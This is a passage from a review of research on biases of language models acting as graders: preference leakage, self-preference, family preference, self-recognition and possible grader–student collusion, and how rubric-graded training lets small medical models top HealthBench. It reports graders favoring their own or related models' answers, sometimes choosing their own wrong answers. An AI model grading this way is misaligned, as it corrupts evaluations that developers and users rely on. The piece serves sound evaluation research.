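The first row casts some doubt on the earlier test of weaker ties. Gemini 2.0 belongs to a later series than Gemini 1.5 Flash, which taught the students, but leakage was 17.5%, compared with only 2.8% for the older and weaker graders from different series. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4o was still grading its own student in the newer one. Even so, using a capable grader from another series does not guarantee a low leakage score.

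### Do graders recognize their students?

The rewriting test can't distinguish shared taste from collusion, so Li and colleagues also gave the graders a recognition test. They adapted Panickssery and colleagues' questions to ask about a grader's students instead of the grader itself. The table shows how often each grader was right when shown one answer and when shown two.

| Grader | One answer | Two answers |
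|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 41.8% | 29.8% |

None of the graders did noticeably better than guessing. If recognition caused the favoritism, we would expect Gemini to stand out here, as it does in the main experiment, but it got fewer than half of the pairs right. But these figures are not very stable. In Li and colleagues' 2025 version, GPT-4o was right 60.0% of the time, Gemini 25.4% and Llama 54.2%.

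Llama's 29.8% is far below the score of a grader with no information, which would get about half right, so something in the answers must have misled it. It may have attributed the better answer to its own student. The human annotators preferred both of the other students to Llama's, so that would usually have been wrong.

The students' answers do contain traces of the teacher. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 80% of the answers and tested whether it could identify which of three teachers was behind each of the rest. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites a study by Wadhwa and colleagues that also found identifiable traces of teachers in students' outputs. A grader could in principle pick up the same traces. But BERT learned from thousands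 of labelled examples, which the graders didn't have, so the comparison doesn't show that BERT is better at noticing style.

Panickssery and colleagues found that models were better at recognizing their own text. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model. GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5% of the time, and the other two did better than chance overall. The models' own summaries were easiest to distinguish from human ones. Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of the GPT models.

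Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90%. As a model became better at recognizing its summaries, its preference for them increased roughly linearly. As controls, they fine-tuned the same models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and these models showed the same relationship. They stress that this supports the idea that recognition causes preference but doesn't prove it. They also had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, so some of the preference may have been deserved.

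In another experiment, they told the grader who had written each summary and sometimes swapped the names. On one of their two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary was labeled with their own name. The names had no clear effect on their choices with the other collection, or on Llama 2's choices with either. Li and colleagues did not show their graders any names.

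Researchers disagree about whether newer models can recognize their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500. Each model had written a tenth of the texts. When the models picked the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, no better than guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked good prose with these two families, and Llama may have made a similar mistake about its student.

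When Bai and colleagues asked the simpler question of whether the model had written the text, average accuracy was 82% for short texts and 72% for long ones, below the 90% a model would have scored by always answering no. GPT-5 almost always answered no, but this doesn't show that it failed to recognize its own texts. In one case it reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea".

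The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Panickssery and colleagues got their best results by showing the model two summaries side by side and reading the probabilities it assigned to each option. With a single summary, only GPT-4 could tell authors apart, and it too tended to answer that it hadn't written any of them. It is also harder for a grader to recognize its student's writing than its own. The two Mistral students share a base model, so a grader has to tell them apart by the traits they picked up from their teachers.

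Researchers can avoid the problem of reluctant answers by examining a model's internal activations. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trains a classifier on these activations to separate the model's own news summaries from those written by people. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an experiment in which Ackerman and colleagues found a pattern in the activations of a small Llama 3 model that they could strengthen or weaken to make the model claim or disclaim a text. This method could test a grader for collusion more directly. If strengthening the pattern raised a student's win rate while the answers stayed the same, recognition would be affecting the verdict.

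The evidence for collusion in these experiments is weak so far. The graders favored their students but couldn't identify them when asked, and the grader with the strongest bias was not especially good at identifying them. Preferences shared by grader and student are enough to explain the leakage. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune a grader to recognize its students, as Panickssery and colleagues had done for a model's own text, so we don't know whether a grader that could recognize its students would favor them more.

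### Attempts to correct the grader

Li and colleagues tested five remedies on pairs of answers that people had already compared. One answer in each pair came from GPT-4 and the other from a related student, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured error bias as the rate at which the grader wrongly chose GPT-4's answer minus the rate at which it wrongly chose the student's. Suppose people preferred the student's answer in 100 pairs and the grader chose GPT-4's in 30 of them, while people preferred GPT-4's answer in 200 pairs and the grader chose the student's in 20. The error bias is 30% − 10% = 20%. A grader with the same error rate in both directions would have an error bias of zero, however high that rate was.

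Three of the remedies need no extra data. The developer can warn the grader against favoring itself, ask it to reason step by step before deciding, or paraphrase the texts before it sees them. The other two remedies are forms of calibration. In the simpler one, the developer runs the grader on held-out pairs, estimates how far its probabilities are skewed toward one side, and subtracts that amount from all its later verdicts. In contextual calibration, the correction for each new pair comes from held-out pairs that resemble it, so a grader that is heavily biased on essays but barely biased on mathematics gets a different correction for each. Contextual calibration reduced the bias most.

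This test has human labels, which the main experiment lacks, but it measures a different bias. In these pairs, a GPT-4 grader chooses between its own answer and its student's, so favoring GPT-4's answer is self-preference and hurts the student. A correction based on these pairs may not work when the student is compared with an unrelated model, where preference leakage would help the student.

A simpler precaution is to keep related models off the grading panel. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) does this for students with fewer than a billion parameters that summarize and classify articles. Its three graders come from Google, Nvidia and Mistral, and none belongs to the same family as the teacher or student. The graders compare each output with the full article, never with the teacher's answer, since that would reward students for imitating the teacher. The majority decides,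 and a finding counts only if it also holds under each grader alone. That last rule would have been useful in Li and colleagues' main experiment, where the result of comparing GPT-4o's and Gemini's students depended on the grader.

### Three Vicuna models on a leaderboard

To see whether leakage affects public rankings, Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2, which uses a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, with Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes. Of the 41 models that appear on both, they examined the Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, which were trained on ChatGPT conversations. These three ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on Chatbot Arena, while the grader itself ranked one place higher. Li and colleagues take Vicuna's larger gain as a sign that leakage can affect a leaderboard more than self-preference does.

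The evidence is too weak to support that. An average of 1.33 places over three models is four places in total, and a few votes could produce the grader's single place. Many things besides a family tie can move a model by a place or two. The Vicuna models' teacher also belonged to an older series than the grader, and that kind of tie produced only 2.8% leakage in the controlled test. Li and colleagues point out that few developers disclose which model taught their students, and that regrading a whole leaderboard with other graders would be very expensive.

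The controlled experiments also don't compare a small student with a larger model, since both students in a pair were always the same size. Still, the shifts are large enough to matter in such a comparison. If Gemini's 13 extra points for its student held against a larger opponent, a student that won 42% of its comparisons under an unrelated grader would win 55% under Gemini.

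## Four model families grading one another

A grader may score models from its own family highly because their answers are good. If Qwen models write the best answers in a test, an accurate grader from any family, including Qwen, will score them highest. Measuring family preference therefore requires separating favoritism from deserved high scores, which Li and colleagues' leakage score can't do.

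*Who Judges Matters* has four families of openly available models grade one another: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. The study doesn't train any student models, so it tests only the effect of a grader and a model belonging to the same family. Models from each family answered 194 prompts from three collections of chat questions. Four answers to a prompt form six pairs, and a grader from each family judged every pair in both orders, which makes 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. An answer got one point for a win and half a point for a tie, averaged over the two orders. If a grader's verdict changed when the order was reversed, both answers got half a point.

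### Comparing graders instead of candidates

The obvious way to check a grader for bias is to compare the scores it gives the four families. By this measure, the Qwen grader looks heavily biased. It gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available points and the other families an average of 46.0%, a difference of 16 percentage points. The Yi grader looks fair, because it gave Yi answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%.

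Most of the contrast between these two graders comes from the quality of the answers. Let P(j, c) be the average share of points that grader j gives to answers from family c. We can split it into three parts:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

The first part is 0.5 because each comparison divides one point between two answers. b(c) is how far family c's answers are above or below average in the eyes of all four graders together, and g(j, c) is any extra support that comes from grader j in particular. The b terms add up to zero over the four families. The g terms add up to zero over the candidates for each grader, and over the graders for each candidate. For family f, the difference between what its grader gives its own family and what it gives the other three on average is therefore

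(4/3) · [b(f) + g(f, f)]

A strong family has a large b(f), so its grader looks biased even if g(f, f) is small. A weak family has a negative b(f), which can hide a real bias. Across the four families, this measure correlated at 0.95 with ability estimated from their wins and losses.

A better comparison is between the score a family's answers get from their own grader and the average they get from the other three. All four graders judge the same answers, so b(f) cancels out, leaving (4/3) · g(f, f). The other three graders gave Qwen answers 54.4% of the points, and the Qwen grader gave them 7.6 percentage points more. Yi answers got 42.1% from the other three and also 7.6 percentage points more from the Yi grader, so the two graders that seemed so different favor their own families equally.

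The table shows the share of points each family's answers received. The lift is the difference between the two shares, in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Family | From its own family's grader | From the other three graders | Lift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 0.7 to 6.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 5.0 to 10.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.6 to 11.1 |
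| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 5.0 to 10.3 |

The overall lift is 6.7 points, with an interval from 5.3 to 8.4. For comparison, the median gap between neighboring models in AlpacaEval 2's top ten was 1.09 points in May 2026. Leaderboard win rates and the lifts in this study measure different things, but a bias of this size could easily reorder models that are close together.

Four positive lifts don't prove that all four graders are biased. Each grader has a fixed number of points to give, so a grader that favors its own family has fewer left for the others. Suppose the Qwen, Gemma and Yi graders each gave their own family 6 points too many and took 2 points from each of the other families. Llama answers would then get 2 points too few from those three graders, and a fair Llama grader would show a lift of 2 points. Llama's actual lift was 3.4, with an interval that includes 2, so the Llama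 grader may have little or no family preference. That would fit the preference leakage experiments, where Llama was the only grader that did not seem to favor its own student.

### Human labels and unstable verdicts

Comparing graders removes differences in quality that all graders see in the same way. To check for differences the graders might have missed, *Who Judges Matters* had three researchers with graduate training in language processing label 400 pairs without knowing which families had written them. The study discarded one researcher's labels, partly because they agreed poorly with the others'. The other two researchers agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of those could be matched to verdicts from all four graders.

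A regression then estimated how much a family tie raises the odds that a grader supports an answer. On these pairs, a tie raised the odds by about 45% without the human labels (coefficient 0.370) and 47% with them (0.382). If graders had favored answers from their own family because those answers were better, the coefficient should have fallen when the labels were added. The labels did help predict the graders' verdicts, so they carried some information about quality. But the two human labelers agreed on only two thirds of the original 400 pairs, and labels this noisy can miss small differences.

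The graders also often changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, in 55.4% of pairs overall and 78.8% for the Gemma grader. Uncertainty alone can't explain Gemma's rate, because a grader that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time will contradict itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Gemma must often have picked whichever answer came first.

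Giving both answers half a point in these cases keeps a grader's habit of choosing the first answer from being counted as family preference, but it also removes any real family preference in those pairs. When the study kept only the pairs with a stable verdict, the overall lift rose to 21.1 points. This isn't a corrected estimate, because Qwen contributes many more of the stable pairs than Gemma does. The lift also ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 combinations of prompt source, grader size and treatment of ties. Leaving out the Qwen grader reduced the main estimate from 6.7 to 3.7 points, while leaving out any other grader raised it slightly. These results therefore establish the direction of the effect much better than its size.

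### The same comparison with newer models

The Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models in this study date from 2024, and stronger graders might be fairer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions that American physicians asked about patient care, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank that answer received from the other seven.

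All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other graders did, by 1.22 positions on average. Moving one answer up a ranking also pushes others down, but this effect is small with eight answers. If the other seven graders each moved their own answer up by one position, a given rival would drop by only about a seventh of a position. Telling the graders which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 positions. We would not expect this if the graders were trying to help themselves.

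This is self-preference rather than family preference, because each model ranked its own text. One of the seven other graders always came from the same family as the writer, so if models also favor text from their own family, the figure of 1.22 is a little low.

Other studies of model families have had mixed results. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared graders in the same way and found that a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters was 2.8% harsher on Qwen output than the other graders were. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested graders that handle images as well as text and found that Qwen-based models favored one another in 9 of 12 pairings. Twelve coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence.

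### Familiar text is easier to predict

One explanation for family preference is that graders favor text they can easily predict. *Who Judges Matters* tested this by recording the probability that each grader assigned to every token in the first 400 characters of an answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for relatives' answers and −1.38 for other answers. This corresponds to a perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p, of about 2 for relatives and 4 for the others. On average, a grader was about as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options in a relative's answer and among four in an unrelated model's answer.

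The study then controlled for how much more predictable one answer in a pair was than the other. Graders tended to support the more predictable answer, and the regression coefficient for a family tie fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

This does not show that predictability causes 61% of family preference. Shared training could make a related model's answer both easier for the grader to predict and closer to what the grader has learned to rate highly. Predictable text may also be better, since mistakes and clumsy sentences tend to be surprising. In addition, a coefficient in this type of regression can change when researchers add a variable unrelated to family ties. A direct test would vary how predictable answers are without changing their quality, but none of these studies did this.

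The study also used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, to measure how similar a candidate's writing style was to the grader's. This similarity had no detectable effect on the verdicts (p = 0.91). That seems to conflict with the rewriting experiments of Li and colleagues, where removing style nearly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini.

The likely reason is that the embedding model mostly measures meaning, not style. Developers train such models mainly to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Two answers that recommend the same way to clean a showerhead will therefore get similar numbers, even if one is a bulleted list with bold headings and the other a chatty paragraph. Token probabilities, by contrast, depend on each word, comma and heading. The study notes that its embeddings don't isolate features such as lists, formatting or hedging,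 so the result is little evidence of whether those features affect a grader.

### Using human scores to remove quality

Comparing graders can't reveal a bias that all of them share. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) instead used human scores as an outside measure of quality. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts, for a total of 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators scored each answer on six qualities, such as completeness, helpfulness and faithfulness to a source, and the same nine models graded all the answers.

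Subtracting the human score from the grader's score would not be enough, because a grader that is generous to everyone would look biased toward itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted this regression instead:

grader's score = α + δ(j) + β(j) · H + γ(j) · [own answer] + λ(F) · [relative's answer] + η + ε

H is the average human score, δ(j) is how generous grader j is in general, and β(j) is how closely its scores follow the human ones. Each bracket equals 1 if the description inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so γ(j) is the grader's self-preference and λ(F) is the family preference of graders in family F. α is a constant, η adjusts for the quality being graded, and ε is noise.

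The GPT and Claude graders favored models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral graders did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, overrated both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT models also overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own, mainly on faithfulness. These effects were small in absolute terms, but most scores fell between 0.9 and the maximum of 1, and a gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be about as large as the bias.

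The human scores are the study's weak point. The three annotators gave identical scores 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.28, partly because nearly all the scores were high. If the human scores miss some of what makes an answer good, the regression will count the missed quality as bias, and strong families will look more biased than weak ones. This could partly explain why the results for GPT and Claude differed from those for Llama and Mistral, but it can't easily explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated Claude 2, one of the weaker models. The GPT and Claude results also held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with ratings from models outside the families they were testing.

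### Using outside models to remove quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use a panel of unrelated models instead of people. Their "gold judgments" are the majority verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They subtract a model's win rate under this panel from the win rate it gives itself. A positive result means the model overrates its own answers.

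One of their comparisons shows why a third opinion is useful. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each judged their own answers against the other's on AlpacaEval prompts. Qwen's answers won 52.3% of the time when Qwen judged and 50.0% when Llama judged. The panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself and Llama had overrated itself by 4.5 points, which counts against the idea that Llama graders are always free of bias. Without the panel's figure, we might have concluded that Qwen was slightly favoring itself.

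The panel is only a rough substitute for human annotators. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, it gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, close to the annotators' 63%. But the panel and the annotators agreed on only 74% of the pairs, and the win rates were close because the disagreements mostly canceled out.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of shared training data, which is closer to the case of a student and its teacher. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of conversations, and the models then overrated their own answers by 2.1 and 1.1 points. The versions that Meta and Alibaba had fine-tuned on their own data overrated theirs by 6.1 and 7.6 points. Shared training data seems to make two models' preferences more similar, even if the models come from different families. But it also makes their answers more alike, so a biased grader has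 less to choose between.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for quality by comparing only equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the answers of 20 other models scores out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Yang and colleagues then measured how often a grader chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted how often it chose one particular answer in both orders when neither was its own.

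Of the 20 models, eight significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored those of others, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers in 74% of the equal pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%.

However, these figures depend on GPT-5 and Gemini being right about which answers are equal. If the two models overrate Claude's answers, a fair Claude grader will choose its own answers less than half the time and appear to be biased against itself. The negative figures are therefore weaker evidence of such a bias than they seem. Comparing how several graders treat the same Claude answers, as in *Who Judges Matters*, would help to show whether the bias is real.

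### When an answer key shows who is right

When questions have known answers, researchers can judge quality without people or a panel. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge (MMLU) and programming. The researchers focused their analysis on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

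When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in one of these mathematics pairs, it was correct 96.6% of the time. Models that were better at a task were also better at grading it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 in the three subjects. But when Qwen's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on MMLU. In such cases, stronger models tended to choose their own answers more often than weaker ones did.

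These two findings are compatible because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose a grader's own answer is correct in 90 of 100 such pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 90 of those and in 9 of the other 10. Its choice is then correct in 90 of the 99 pairs where it chooses its own answer, or 91%, even though it chooses the other answer in only 1 of the 10 pairs where its own is wrong. An average over all the pairs would hide the problem on the hard questions, where a reliable grader is most useful.

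Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, asked whether a grader that chooses its own wrong answer is showing self-preference at all. A grader that would itself answer 12 to a problem will probably accept 12 from anyone. A grader that can't follow the problem may be choosing more or less at random. In both cases, the mistake has nothing to do with who wrote the answer.

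Their test changes the author and keeps the difficulty the same. They took questions on which the grader's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured the probability that it chose this answer over a better one. They then replaced the grader's answer with a wrong or inferior answer to the same question by another model (a stand-in) and measured the probability again. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference:

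s(own bad answer against the better one) − s(stand-in's bad answer against the better one)

Here s is the probability that the grader chooses the bad answer, averaged over both orders. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models and 37,448 pairs. The table shows some of the results, with the last column in percentage points.

| Test | Grader | Chose its own bad answer | Excess over the stand-in |
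|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| AlpacaEval | Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| News summaries | GPT-4 | 49.2% | −17.8 |

On average, the graders' behavior toward the stand-ins accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. After correcting for this, about half of the experiments no longer showed significant self-preference. The remaining self-preference was concentrated in certain models, including several of the larger Qwen ones. Strong models make few mistakes, so some of these figures rest on few examples, such as the 20 behind Qwen2.5-72B's result in mathematics.

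The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, shows what the baseline corrects. Chen, Wang and colleagues had found that it overrated its own answers by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version, and concluded that larger models are less biased. But a grader that chooses at random gives every model a win rate of about 50%, so a weak model that can't tell good answers from bad will overrate itself by about 40 points without favoring anyone. With the baseline, the small model's self-preference disappears, while the 14-billion-parameter model keeps an excess of 9.2 points.

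The last row of the table revisits the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used to link self-recognition with self-preference. When GPT-5 judged GPT-4's summary to be the worse of the two, GPT-4 chose it less often than it chose a stand-in's inferior summary. This comparison may understate GPT-4's self-preference, because the stand-ins were mostly newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and their summaries could have been better than GPT-4's even when both lost to the same opponent. This is less of a concern on questions with an answer key, and restricting the stand-ins to the same wrong answer gave broadly similar results.

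The baseline also weakens the evidence for one proposed remedy, which is to have graders reason at length before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that graders chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this, but Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit after subtracting the baseline. With reasoning, the excess for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points in mathematics but fell from 10.3 to −4.8 points on MMLU.

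Some of the stand-ins came from the grader's own model family, which could have hidden a family preference. If graders favored models from their own family nearly as much as themselves, leaving those stand-ins out should have raised the measured self-preference, but it barely changed. Family preference may therefore be weak in these tests, although there may have been too few of these stand-ins to make a difference.

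A student can still benefit from what Roytburg and colleagues count as grader error. If a teacher wrongly believes the answer to a problem is 12 and its student learns that answer, the teacher is likely to accept it when grading the student. The teacher would accept the same answer from an unrelated model, so the baseline comparison correctly shows no favoritism. But an unrelated model's errors are more likely to differ from the teacher's, so the teacher will catch more of them. This gives the student an advantage even though the teacher grades every model the same way.

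## Small medical models that outscore larger ones on HealthBench

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, which tests models on requests such as a patient's message about a rash or a doctor's request for a referral letter. Unlike medical exam questions, these have no answer key, so the answers are scored with rubrics that physicians wrote. The grader only decides whether an answer meets each criterion, which should leave less room for bias than picking the better of two answers. Several groups have since trained small models that outscore much larger ones on HealthBench, including a 27-billion-parameter model that beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

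### From criteria to a score

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria. According to *TheraAgent* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to it. Each criterion sets one expectation, such as a correct fact or advice to seek urgent care. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, it carries positive points or, if it describes a fault, negative ones. The grader, normally GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion without seeing how many points it is worth. A script then adds up the points. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, write the score of an answer y as

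r(y) = (sum of pⱼ over the criteria that y meets) / (sum of all positive pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the number of points for criterion j. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, usually multiplied by 100.

*HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample rubric of this kind for a question about cutaneous leishmaniasis, a parasitic infection that causes skin ulcers. The rubric's positive criteria add up to 39 points. Suppose an answer earns 20 points by naming the recommended drugs (8), explaining that treatment depends on the species of parasite and other factors (7), and using natural language (5). If it doesn't mention that garlic and turmeric are no cure, it loses 9 points and scores 11/39, or 28%. Adding a sentence to say so would raise the score to 51%. Another criterion deducts 8 points from an answer that calls confirming the diagnosis crucial. It was probably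 meant to penalize answers that don't say this, but a grader that followed it as written would penalize good advice.

HealthBench-Hard consists of 1,000 especially difficult conversations. HealthBench Professional is a separate set of 525 tasks that physicians wrote about consultations, documentation and medical research. Its official grader is GPT-5.4, and it corrects for length:

adjusted score = r(y) − 0.0000294 × (ℓ − 2,000)

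Here ℓ is the length of the answer in characters, so every extra 500 characters lowers the score by about 1.5 points out of 100. The original HealthBench does not correct for length.

OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors' verdicts agree with one another, the technology news site The Decoder reported. OpenAI also claims that GPT-5.4 outperforms doctors on HealthBench Professional, even when the doctors have unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 is also the official grader, so self-preference may have contributed to that result.

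### A 27-billion-parameter model above GPT-6 Astra

Chen, Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adapt Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters to medicine. For each training prompt, the student model writes eight answers and receives a score for each. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. A teacher's answer can replace one of the eight only if it scores higher than the student's best. As the student improves, fewer of the teacher's answers qualify, until training uses hardly any.

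In ordinary training of this kind, the student learns little from a teacher's answer. The update for each token is proportional to A · p · ∇log p, where A is how far the answer's score lies above the group's average and p is the probability the student already assigns to the token. A phrase the student would almost never write therefore has almost no effect, though it may be what the student most needs to learn. For tokens with p below 0.1, Chen, Xie and colleagues cancel the factor p, which leaves A · ∇log p. The student then learns unfamiliar phrases about as quickly as in ordinary fine-tuning, but only from answers that score well.

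Several models supplied the training signal and the test scores.

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Teacher in the main comparisons | GPT-5 Chat or DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Writer of the medical training rubrics | GPT-5 Chat |
| Training grader | A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts |
| Test grader for HealthBench and Hard | GPT-4.1 |
| Test grader for Professional | GPT-5.4 |

The training also included multiple-choice questions, which a script scored against an answer key. For the released 9B and 27B models, Chen, Xie and colleagues added more questions and 20,000 rubric tasks from a public collection. They don't name the teacher of these two models or the base model of the training grader. Even so, training and testing are clearly linked, because the training grader learned its verdicts from the model that graded HealthBench.

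The next table compares the released models with the Qwen models they came from and with several large models. Medbullets and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice tests, the latter at specialist level.

| Model | Professional | HealthBench | Hard | Medbullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-3-27B | 71.4 | 70.1 | 49.4 | 87.3 | 48.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-3-9B | 68.3 | 67.2 | 45.3 | 84.4 | 38.7 |
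| Qwen3.8-27B | 33.3 | 55.5 | 30.6 | 80.5 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.9 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 77.0 | 28.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 57.8 | 32.1 | 88.9 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.8 | 59.9 | 40.5 | 88.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4 | 53.5 | 21.5 | 89.9 | 72.0 |

Training more than doubled the 27B model's score on HealthBench Professional, putting it 8.9 points above GPT-6 Astra. The same training added only 7.3 points on MedXpertQA, where the model remained 16 points behind Astra and 24 behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini has the best MedXpertQA score in the table but scores below both HuatuoGPT-3 models on every version of HealthBench. These results are consistent, since a model can write better replies despite having less specialist medical knowledge. They don't show that the small model is better at medicine overall, and GPT-6 Astra might regain its lead with the same training.

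The graders and Astra are all OpenAI models, so a preference for models from the same family can't easily explain the win over Astra. But the students may have acquired some of the graders' preferences through training, as may have happened with the Gemma model that beat GPT-4 Turbo.

### What the rubrics taught

In smaller experiments, Chen, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with one type of reward at a time, using GPT-5 Chat as the teacher.

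| Reward | HealthBench | Medbullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.1 | 30.7 | 11.7 |
| Answer key only | 24.2 | 64.5 | 24.8 |
| Rubrics only | 63.7 | 44.8 | 12.5 |
| Both | 65.4 | 64.0 | 24.9 |

Rubric training raised the HealthBench score by almost 42 points and left specialist knowledge nearly unchanged. Training with an answer key more than doubled both multiple-choice scores but had little effect on HealthBench. The base model started with a low HealthBench score because it had not yet learned to hold a conversation, which exaggerates the gain from rubric training. Alibaba's chat version of the same model scores 45.9. Still, a developer who saw only the HealthBench scores would have thought the answer-key training was almost useless.

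The teacher's text contributed less than the rubrics. Ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-5 Chat's answers scored only 30.4 on HealthBench, while reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 59.8. When the student had to keep learning from GPT-5 Chat's answers throughout, it scored 52.7, close to GPT-5 Chat's own 51.9. Replacing GPT-5 Chat with DeepSeek-V3.2, which is from a different model family than the graders, raised the score from 65.4 to 67.2. If the high scores came from an inherited GPT style, we would expect the score to fall, although DeepSeek's answers also included its reasoning and may have been better teaching material.

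Chen, Xie and colleagues regraded the DeepSeek-taught student and the ordinary Qwen3-8B to check that the gain didn't depend on one grader. The student led by 21.3 points under GPT-4.1, 22.2 under the training grader and 23.3 under GPT-5 Chat. These graders aren't independent, since one was trained using GPT-4.1 and another was used to write the training rubrics. A grader from another company would have been a better test.

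The DeepSeek-taught student and HuatuoGPT-3-9B both scored 67.2 on HealthBench, but on Professional the student scored 37.1 and HuatuoGPT-3-9B scored 68.3. This gap is hard to explain. HuatuoGPT-3-9B had a newer base model, richer rubrics and more varied tasks, which may have prepared it better for clinicians' requests. Shorter answers would also have helped, because only Professional penalizes length. But for length alone to explain the 31-point gap, its answers would have to be about 10,600 characters shorter on average than the student's.

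### Changing the training grader

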